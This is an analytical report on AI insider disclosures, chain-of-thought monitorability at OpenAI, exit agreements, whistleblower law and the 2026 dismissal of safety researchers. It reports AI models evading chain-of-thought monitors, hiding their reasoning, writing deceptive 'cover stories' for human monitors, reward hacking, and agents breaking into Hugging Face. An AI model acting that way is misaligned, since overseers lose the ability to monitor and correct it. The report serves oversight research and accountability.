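Pachocki accepted that monitoring could become harder, but said it would be "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Raschka reached a similar conclusion about Astra. According to 华尔街见闻, he argues that more capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need less room for rough work. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than its sibling Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret. He sees no evidence linking Astra's fall in monitorability to the loop.

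This is a good explanation of why Astra's reasoning is shorter, but a less convincing one of why it reveals less about misbehaviour, because even a short chain of thought can include "I'll fake the test result". According to Understanding AI, smarter models may naturally write less, and the looped design also seems to have had an effect.

OpenAI returned to the question on 10 November with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. As proxies for monitorability, the researchers measured how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control the chain of thought it does write. Better text prediction by the base model (the model after pretraining) and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning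 and model-generated data could increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

The paper makes the source's second claim more plausible. OpenAI now accepts that some architectural changes can help a model reason without writing its reasoning down, the effect described in The Information's report. But the paper's summary doesn't identify those changes as recurrent depth or quantify their effects on Astra's results. It also links controllability to reinforcement learning and model-generated data, which is another reason not to treat the 60.9% figure as confirmation of the leak.

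OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. The researchers also stressed that a model's ability to change its chain of thought doesn't prove that it intends to deceive. A high controllability score is therefore a reason to worry about monitoring, but it doesn't measure how often monitoring fails.

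The most direct test would be to train two versions of a model that differ only in whether they loop, and compare how much their reasoning reveals. OpenAI could do this at a small scale, and may have done so, since it needs some basis for its confidence that the architecture wasn't responsible. An insider who could say whether OpenAI ran this comparison, and what it found, would add more than a second source confirming that Astra loops.

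Claims about the effects of training can also go out of date quickly. In March, OpenAI wrote that controllability decreases with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. In November, it wrote that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. Both findings may be correct for the models and training methods studied. But an engineer who left the company in the spring might sincerely repeat the earlier finding as if it described OpenAI's newest models.

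By late November 2026, the claim that Astra uses recurrent depth was very likely true, though OpenAI's public replies did not specify how much of the model loops or how often. The claim that looping made Astra harder to monitor was plausible but unproven. The wider trend had continued with Astra's successor. According to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the successor was better than Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

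None of this shows whether an automated grader saw Astra's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. A grader that penalised revealing passages could have made the reasoning less informative, but so could every factor in OpenAI's November study, so a regulator who sees monitorability fall shouldn't conclude that a grader was to blame. The regulator still has reason to ask about graders when the architecture is known to have changed, because a model can have both a loop and a faulty grader.

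### Warnings from insiders

The Astra leak can be checked because it named a technique. Other insiders have made alarming claims about the same subject without identifying a practice an auditor could look for.

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed them around the start of October. They deny being The Information's source. In a joint letter signed with their names, they wrote that the "monitorability of frontier models is degrading" and called on companies that rely on monitorability not to go ahead with developments that reduce it further. Korbak and Balesni were unusually well qualified to judge, since they are the contacts for the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

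The letter's statement that monitorability is declining has held up well at OpenAI. The company's results for Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra point the same way, as does its November paper. Korbak is a co-author of that paper, for work he did while at OpenAI, so it isn't independent of him. Still, it is significant that OpenAI published findings that support the general concern of someone it had just dismissed. But the statement doesn't identify which training decisions caused the decline or give an auditor a particular run to examine.

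*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on 24 November, draws on a larger group of more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

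The number of sources is good evidence that the debate is real and concern is widespread, but much weaker evidence about how the companies train their models. Someone can know about an argument among colleagues without having seen a training run, and many of the sources may be relying on the same test results. Mills doesn't say how many of her sources had first-hand knowledge of each technical claim.

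In one of her article's two passages about methods, she warns that more capable models get better at reward hacking. This is a general problem with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI had published examples in 2025. The passage doesn't show what any particular grader received.

The other passage comes closer to a disclosure. According to Mills's sources, researchers say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. The first behaviour resembles Astra's simulated attacks without written reasoning. But the article doesn't specify which models did this, in which tests or how often. With those details, an auditor could ask for the transcripts.

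The phrase "cover story" is not enough to establish what a grader rewarded. The model could have learned to write cover stories because a grader rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, or it may have worked out that people read its reasoning. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would need the grader's inputs, which none of the quoted sources described.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the article in general terms. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the release of models. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. The delay is the easiest claim in either reply to check, because it should be recorded in schedules and approvals.

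### The claims compared

The table separates the two claims in the Astra leak, because the evidence for one is much stronger than for the other.

| Claim | Who made it | Company's answer | Later evidence | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | An anonymous source, through The Information | OpenAI didn't deny it; its researchers said they had limited the use of looping | OpenAI's statements take an architectural change for granted | Very likely true; extent unknown |
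| Recurrent depth makes Astra reveal less of its thinking | The same report | OpenAI said the architecture hadn't caused the drop | Monitorability fell; OpenAI found that some architectural changes help models reason without a chain of thought | Plausible; cause unproven |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki, by name | He was speaking for the company | No independent check | Unverified, but easy for an auditor to check |
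| The monitorability of frontier models is degrading (warning) | Korbak, Balesni and Wang, by name | Pachocki shared the concern about monitorability | Falls in OpenAI's tests of Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Well supported for OpenAI; identifies no training practice |
| Advanced internal models hide reasoning or write cover stories (warning) | Anonymous sources, through Mills | General statements about safety | Astra carried out some simulated attacks without written reasoning | Too unspecific to check |

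These cases are a selective sample of what insiders know and have tried to report. An insider's claim reaches the public only if someone notices a fact, thinks it matters and risks passing it on, and a journalist then decides to publish it. Reporters may drop claims they can't confirm, so published disclosures could be more accurate than insiders' claims in general. Later checks are also selective, because outsiders can most easily assess claims that a company's own publications address.

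Recurrent depth was also unusually newsworthy, because researchers had worried for years that models would stop reasoning in readable text and the report appeared just before a major release. A reward program that passes an extra field to a grader is much less newsworthy, and the engineers who wrote it may not know that anything is wrong. The most precise published numbers on that problem came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reports.

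## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the right-to-warn letter

For several years, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and threatened those who refused with the loss of their shares. Few outsiders knew, because the agreement also required people to keep its terms secret. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed the practice on 17 May 2024. Five days later, a second report in Vox reproduced key documents.

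### How the agreement worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which often makes up most of their expected pay. The equity vests, or becomes theirs, on a schedule in their contract. Employees tend to assume that a company can't take back vested equity, just as it can't take back salary it has already paid. Because OpenAI was a private company, they couldn't sell their equity on a stock market and had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for people to sell.

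Departing employees received a general release, in which the signer gives up legal claims against the company. Under the separation letter, anyone with vested equity had to sign the release within 60 days to keep that equity. But in two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. One person asked for another week to study them, and a representative refused. Another asked for two more weeks, and the company replied that failing to sign "could impact your equity". A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

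Besides waiving legal claims, the release restricted what signatories could say about OpenAI. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around the end of May 2024, quotes the main clauses. Signatories promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. This nondisparagement clause applied even to true statements and had no end date. Signatories also had to keep the terms of the agreement confidential "now and forever", and anyone who broke these promises became liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur.

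Former employees were also still bound by the confidentiality agreements they signed when they joined. The table gives an example of a statement each promise could prevent.

| Promise | When people made it | What it could stop them from saying |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | On joining | "In this training run, the grader received the chain of thought" |
| Nondisparagement | On leaving | "The safeguards OpenAI has published are inadequate" |
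| Secrecy about the agreement | On leaving | "I have promised not to criticise OpenAI" |

A former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pointed out in a comment on the LessWrong post that confidentiality already covers any criticism based on what someone saw inside the company. The nondisparagement clause therefore further restricts only criticism based on public information, and removing it doesn't free an engineer to reveal what a grader received.

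Most people signed, according to Vox. When one person refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI made a different threat, that he would be ineligible for future tender offers unless he signed. He would still own his equity but might never be able to sell it, and OpenAI could truthfully say that it hadn't taken it back. The incorporation documents of the company that held the equity allowed OpenAI to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero and to decide which employees took part in a tender offer.

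### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later. He refused to sign the exit agreement. In a LessWrong discussion started by simeon_c, he explained that he wanted to keep his ability "to criticize the company in the future", although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say.

Kokotajlo found the equity hard to value but thought it would have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. When another user asked what he meant, he said it was as if the family had $15 and gave up another $85. The equity was therefore worth at least 85/15, or about 5.7 times, everything else the family owned. TIME puts its value at approximately $2 million, which would leave the family with roughly $350,000 without it.

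He still had to honour the confidentiality agreement from when he joined. In effect, he was prepared to give up about $2 million for the right to give warnings, even though he still could not disclose confidential information. His willingness to give up that much is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that his warnings were right.

### Who knew, and whom OpenAI released

The day after Piper's first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said he hadn't known about the provision and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and the team had caught it about a month earlier.

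The documents made these statements harder to believe. Kwon had signed the separation letter, which set out the 60-day condition in plain language. Altman had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew how OpenAI was treating departing staff, since an executive can sign a long document without reading every clause. But when Vox asked how the clauses had got there without his knowledge, the company did not directly answer. Altman's statement that OpenAI had never clawed back equity may well have been true, but a threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out.

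On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. On that wording, Kokotajlo would keep his. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was also releasing most past employees from their promise not to criticise it. Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* noted an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Piper later wrote on LessWrong that this exception covered OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and probably the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI. If so, some of the people best placed to compare OpenAI and Anthropic were still not free to criticise OpenAI.

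Outsiders could not easily tell whom OpenAI had released. The LessWrong post estimated that over 500 people might have signed, but found only five who had publicly reported their release. One former employee gave a possible reason for the low number. OpenAI's email had released them from the nondisparagement clause but not from the duty to keep the agreement secret, so they didn't feel able to mention their release until they had asked the human resources department for permission.

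Piper was confident that the release was genuine and widespread. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to beforehand all told her that OpenAI had released them, and she hadn't heard from anyone it had refused. People who had signed before 2019 didn't reliably receive the email but could get a release by asking. So the lack of public announcements was poor evidence that most people were still bound by the agreement.

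Anthropic had also used nondisparagement terms, in severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the United States. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had never tied them to vested equity and was removing them from its standard agreements. People who had signed could say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. These terms were less coercive than OpenAI's, but an outsider who didn't know about them could have misread a former employee's silence in the same way.

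### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator that protects investors. On 1 July, they wrote to the SEC's chairman, asking the agency to investigate the agreements.

The complaint relied partly on SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits impeding anyone from communicating with the agency about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. According to Whistleblower Network News, the whistleblowers objected that OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC. They also alleged that the company required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

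OpenAI had already changed its exit documents by then, but correcting its contracts doesn't necessarily protect a company from a penalty. In 2015, in its first case about such agreements, the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR even though KBR agreed to change the wording and contact people who had signed.

The whistleblowers' lawyer told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, July 2024). The newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC did not comment, but this revealed little because its investigations are usually confidential. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman asking for the updated agreements and details of any SEC investigations since 2023. Grassley (2024) also asked how often employees had requested permission to disclose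 information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The answers would have helped show whether the contracts had kept information from regulators, which their wording alone cannot establish.

Even when a company obeys Rule 21F-17, the rule is of limited use to an engineer who discovers that a grader read the model's chain of thought, because it protects communication about possible violations of securities law. The engineer's report would be covered if, for example, the company might have misled investors about how it trained the model, but not merely because the training was unwise.

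### The letter of 4 June 2024

Twelve days after OpenAI released its former staff from their non-disparagement terms, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who was still at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic. The other six signed anonymously. They were two former OpenAI employees and all four of the current OpenAI employees who signed.

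The letter argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. It asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or retaliate against such criticism by hindering a vested economic benefit.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
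3. They would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and the public, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property had appropriate protection.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI's exit agreement conflicted with the first principle. The phrase "any vested economic benefit" would cover both cancellation of equity and exclusion from a tender offer, which matters because Vox noted that OpenAI had not yet committed to ending such exclusions. The fourth principle is much more demanding, because it would sometimes protect a former employee who broke a confidentiality agreement. For example, an engineer who had reported a faulty grader internally without result could then tell a newspaper.

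In response, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said it already had channels for concerns, including an anonymous hotline. A company hotline wouldn't satisfy the letter's second principle unless staff could also use it to raise concerns with regulators and an independent organisation, and could verify that it was anonymous.

The right-to-warn letter gives a warning without disclosing specifics. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raised this obvious complaint in its title. It would be unfair to hold this against the signatories, since they were asking for permission to make disclosures. Their silence about specifics doesn't show whether they had important facts to disclose.

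### Does whistleblower law miss the danger?

The letter called ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. The argument was sound for many training decisions. For example, US law in June 2024 did not forbid developers from letting a grader read a model's chain of thought. Most whistleblower laws would therefore not have protected an engineer who reported the practice as dangerous.

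The argument is weaker when the developer has said something false. If a company tells its customers or investors that no grader saw the chain of thought, an engineer who knows otherwise may be reporting deception, which can be illegal even if the training was not. So existing law may have offered more help to someone exposing a false claim about training than to someone exposing a reckless decision that the company had described honestly.

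Relying on this defence would still have been risky, because a developer that states only an aim hasn't lied if it falls short. Even with a firmer claim, the engineer would have to judge whether it was false and whether it mattered to investors or customers. Few engineers can judge that without a lawyer, and the exit agreement's seven-day deadline left little time to find one.

Legislators can close this gap by protecting reports of serious danger as well as reports of crimes. US law already protects federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. California and the European Union have since adopted laws that partly address the problem at AI companies.

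### Trade secrets and security

The strongest reason for a company to reject the letter's fourth principle is that publication is irreversible. Competitors and hostile governments can read whatever an employee makes public, and the employee may not realise which technical details are valuable to them.

The letter treated public disclosure as a fallback. Its signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. The letter did not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. Leaving this to each employee gives the company little assurance that its secrets are safe, but a company that makes the decision itself can declare an ineffective process adequate.

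The risk also depends on what is disclosed. The leak about Astra gave competitors a clue about OpenAI's architecture. A report of a grader error like Anthropic's would give them much less to copy, and Anthropic published the details of that error itself. A company could therefore let staff disclose departures from its published training practices without allowing them to publish its code or model designs.

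### What happens when laws narrow these clauses

Frontier AI companies are too few, and their exit agreements too secret, for anyone to measure statistically what the clauses suppress. But economists have studied a similar change in the wider economy, which came in 2019 and 2020 when California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) to hide certain kinds of unlawful conduct at work. In these studies, "NDA" also covers nondisparagement agreements.

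Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, used the new laws to study employer reviews on the website Glassdoor. They compared changes in these three states with changes elsewhere, and also compared industries that use NDAs heavily with industries that use them less. If ΔY is the change in an outcome such as the average rating, the design in simplified form is

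effect = (ΔY in high-NDA industries − ΔY in low-NDA industries) in the three states − the same difference in other states.

The subtraction removes national trends and anything that affected all industries in a state equally, but not the effects of an event that happened to affect NDA-heavy industries in those three states at the same time.

The average rating fell by about 5% in the working paper and about 6% in the version published in 2026, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). For an employer with 3.5 stars out of five, 6% is about 0.2 stars. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. The section of reviews on an employer's disadvantages became about 8% longer, while the section on advantages did not change. This suggests that the agreements had been holding back criticism in particular.

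Sockin and colleagues doubt that ratings fell because workplaces got worse, since employers have more reason to behave well when staff can expose them. Reviewers also became about 20% less likely to conceal details of their identity, such as their job title, which suggests that they were less afraid of retaliation. Between 20% and 30% of the effects on ratings and concealment could be due to news coverage of NDAs, so people's beliefs about their contracts seem to matter as well as the law. Hilton similarly argued on LessWrong that enforcing OpenAI's agreement would have looked terrible for the company, so the agreement's main effect depended on how constrained each person felt. He added that some signatories may never have noticed the clause.

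Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, compared press coverage of companies headquartered in the three states with coverage of companies headquartered elsewhere between 2018 and 2021. After the laws took effect, newspapers and other business media published more negative non-financial stories about the affected companies, especially on legal issues, but there was no detectable increase in positive ones. More of the articles cited employees as sources. Investors also reacted more strongly to the coverage, which suggests that it contained new information.

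The increase came from companies with larger workforces and more media attention. Holstead and colleagues suggest that the source of a leak is harder to identify in a large workforce. Frontier AI companies attract a lot of attention, but only a few people may know about a particular grader, so an engineer who leaks information about it can be easy to identify even at a large company.

Narrowing these agreements may lead employers to avoid hiring people they expect to complain. Chen, Ma and Zhang, in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, studied more than 50,000 US startups and found that reforms weakening NDAs in sexual harassment cases reduced the hiring of women by about 8%. The effect was concentrated among junior women and in small or male-dominated startups. If AI companies reacted the same way, they might hire fewer people inclined to question their safety practices.

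None of these studies shows that staff would reveal more about how their employers train AI models. The state laws dealt with misconduct at work and did not change the protection of trade secrets. Holstead and colleagues found no change in financial news, which is consistent with the laws' limited scope. The research is good evidence that broad agreements suppress criticism, but an engineer's knowledge of reward code would usually remain confidential after such a reform.

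### Reading praise and silence from former staff

An agreement that forbids only criticism makes former staff seem to think better of the company than they do, because they can praise it publicly but not criticize it. This particularly affected OpenAI's safety staff. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had focused on long-term risks had left in the previous several months.

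Suppose a former employee with a serious criticism would voice it publicly 30% of the time if free to do so, but only 2% of the time under a nondisparagement agreement, while one with no criticism always stays silent. Without an agreement, silence is weak evidence that a former employee has no criticism, because critics would also stay silent 70% of the time. Under an agreement that figure rises to 98%, so silence is almost no evidence that the person has no criticism.

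Outsiders can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that anyone silent is bound by an agreement. The LessWrong post listed former OpenAI staff who had moved into AI policy or safety evaluation and might have been unable to criticise the company. Three people were later removed from the list after saying they had never signed, and a fourth after reporting a recent release from the agreement. It is safer to ask former employees directly whether any agreement restricts their criticism, whether that restriction is mutual, and whether they still hold equity that the company controls.

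Equity can discourage criticism even without a threat. Fortune (2026) quoted Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had started his own company, describing his vested equity as a "huge proportion of my net worth." He said he was stressed about what would happen to it. A regulator should know about such a stake before relying on a former employee's praise, though Ho's stake doesn't mean he was hiding anything.

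The former employee at METR said fear of financial penalties had never affected their own decisions. They thought confidentiality agreements, AI companies' informal power over collaborators, and researchers' wish to remain neutral experts did more to suppress criticism of the companies on safety. A release from nondisparagement changes none of these. After OpenAI released former staff from their nondisparagement terms, some criticised the company openly. Fortune reported that twelve of them sought to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit roots, an argument they could make without revealing how OpenAI trained a model.

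The METR employee also liked a proposal that would apply directly to claims about training. A company would underline specific public statements, and employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions for the company to display beside them. If a developer underlined "no automated grader saw this model's chain of thought", an engineer who knew of one run where a grader saw it by mistake could say so without resigning or contacting a reporter. If no caveats appeared, that would be some evidence for the claim, provided the engineers who built the graders trusted the system to keep them anonymous.

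## Dismissals, leak investigations and other costs of speaking

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after an internal investigation prompted by the leak about Astra's architecture. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers call this a pretext and say OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute.

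Exit agreements restrict people who have already left, but a dismissal also affects the people who stay, because they have to guess what their former colleague did wrong and whether they are doing it too.

### What the three were working on

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing efforts to develop models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies not to develop such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and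 a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Korbak was in touch with outsiders for a different reason. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks autonomously) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR conduct a limited inquiry and assigned Korbak to work with METR, which hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs. Korbak says he and Greenblatt communicated on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

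Both researchers therefore had work reasons to talk to the man OpenAI later suspected. Permission to discuss the Hugging Face logs would not have covered Astra's design. Balesni's proposal was much closer to that design because it was about architectures that hide a model's reasoning, and a careless remark could have revealed what OpenAI was building. A record of what OpenAI authorised him to share would be valuable evidence.

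### The investigation and the reasons given

Within weeks of The Information's report on Astra, an OpenAI official announced internally that the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages to him. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages, a setting that deletes messages after a set time. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

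Greenblatt told the Journal that he was not the source of any leak of confidential information to The Information. METR has since hired him.

The three describe different reasons for their dismissals:

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI didn't tell him what he had said wrong or when |
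| Balesni | He was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI's leaders also cited their use of disappearing messages. All three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

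Wang's account is the easiest to check. According to Financial Express, she says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and again after opening the email. IT records should show whether she made both requests, and the mail server's logs may show how many of the executive's messages she opened.

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to members of OpenAI's board and its safety committees. They denied leaking to The Information or dealing with outsiders beyond the scope of their jobs. They wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that Korbak had believed he was following OpenAI's policies. The company was developing some of those policies while the Hugging Face investigation was under way.

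They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve the monitorability of its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and the wider safety field. They also wanted it to set clear limits on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

The Indian Express (2026) printed OpenAI's reply of 9 October in full. The company's research leaders wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said they agreed with the letter on monitorability and outside assessors. They gave no details, saying they generally keep employment matters private.

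OpenAI later told NPR that the three fired researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the company as saying it found a "pattern of misconduct".

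In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the newsletter writer thezvi accepts that legal, ethical and practical considerations could make it hard for OpenAI to explain itself even if it acted properly. For example, describing a leaked design would disclose it again. But he gives OpenAI little credit for endorsing the letter's recommendations, because he thinks it would have expressed support whether or not it was sincere.

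### What remains unproven

OpenAI has not shown publicly that any of the three gave confidential information to anyone, and its published statements do not accuse them of being The Information's source. One would expect somebody hiding a leak to use disappearing messages, but safety researchers also have obvious reasons to be careful about security, and Korbak called such messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Any messages that the app deleted can't be used as evidence for or against the researchers.

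The researchers know what they wrote to Greenblatt and what OpenAI told them when it dismissed them, but they are inferring its motive. OpenAI had previously tolerated much public criticism from them, which counts against their inference. While working there, Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. If OpenAI had wanted to dismiss them merely for speaking out, it could have done so earlier, though the leak investigation may have provided a justification it had previously lacked.

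The dismissals may not have been retaliation, since investigators under pressure can sincerely reach the wrong conclusion. Balesni said that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". OpenAI also had reason to be nervous. Free Press Journal reported that the dismissals came only weeks after the arrest of a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at the company.

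Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, takes a harsher view in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. The three, who help AI whistleblowers, argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. The dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The argument assumes that the researchers shared only what evaluators were supposed to see, which is the point in dispute.

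### What has happened since

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November.

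A letter from members of the minority party can't force a company to answer. The Democrats may soon be able to, because they will control both chambers of Congress, and with them the power to subpoena, from 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A committee could then demand the investigation file instead of a summary of it.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the suit claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. No court has tested the allegations. Although the suit is about the agents' attacks rather than the dismissals, it could make internal documents about safety complaints public.

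Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but so far it has not. On the day of the lawsuit, the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. However, thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found them unacceptable.

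Former staff have mostly sided with the three in public, while thezvi noted soon after the dismissals that people still at OpenAI had not commented. That silence is weak evidence of their views, because employees who thought the company was right might not want to attack former colleagues, and those who thought it was wrong might be afraid of losing their jobs.

### Two earlier dismissals

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The Information first reported the dismissals. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* adds that they followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two were accused of leaking. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged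 leaks* suggested the leak about Q*, an OpenAI reasoning project, partly because the two researchers' profiles fitted it. That is very weak evidence, since many of their colleagues would have fitted it too.

Aschenbrenner later said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he was really dismissed for taking concerns about OpenAI's security to the board. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. Office politics is another possible reason. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that he appears not to have signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's reinstatement, which 95% of staff signed.

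Aschenbrenner's case differs from those of Korbak, Balesni and Wang because he says OpenAI told him explicitly that it fired him for sharing a document. Outsiders could therefore argue about whether that deserved dismissal, and thezvi thinks the explanation made OpenAI look worse. If it did, OpenAI may have learned to say less about why it dismisses people.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed the vice-president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow erotic conversations, and that the company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She said the allegation was absolutely false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Nobody accused her of leaking, so the date of the discrimination complaint would be more useful for judging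 this case than a confidentiality policy. If the colleague complained before she objected to the product, it would be harder to argue that her objections prompted the complaint.

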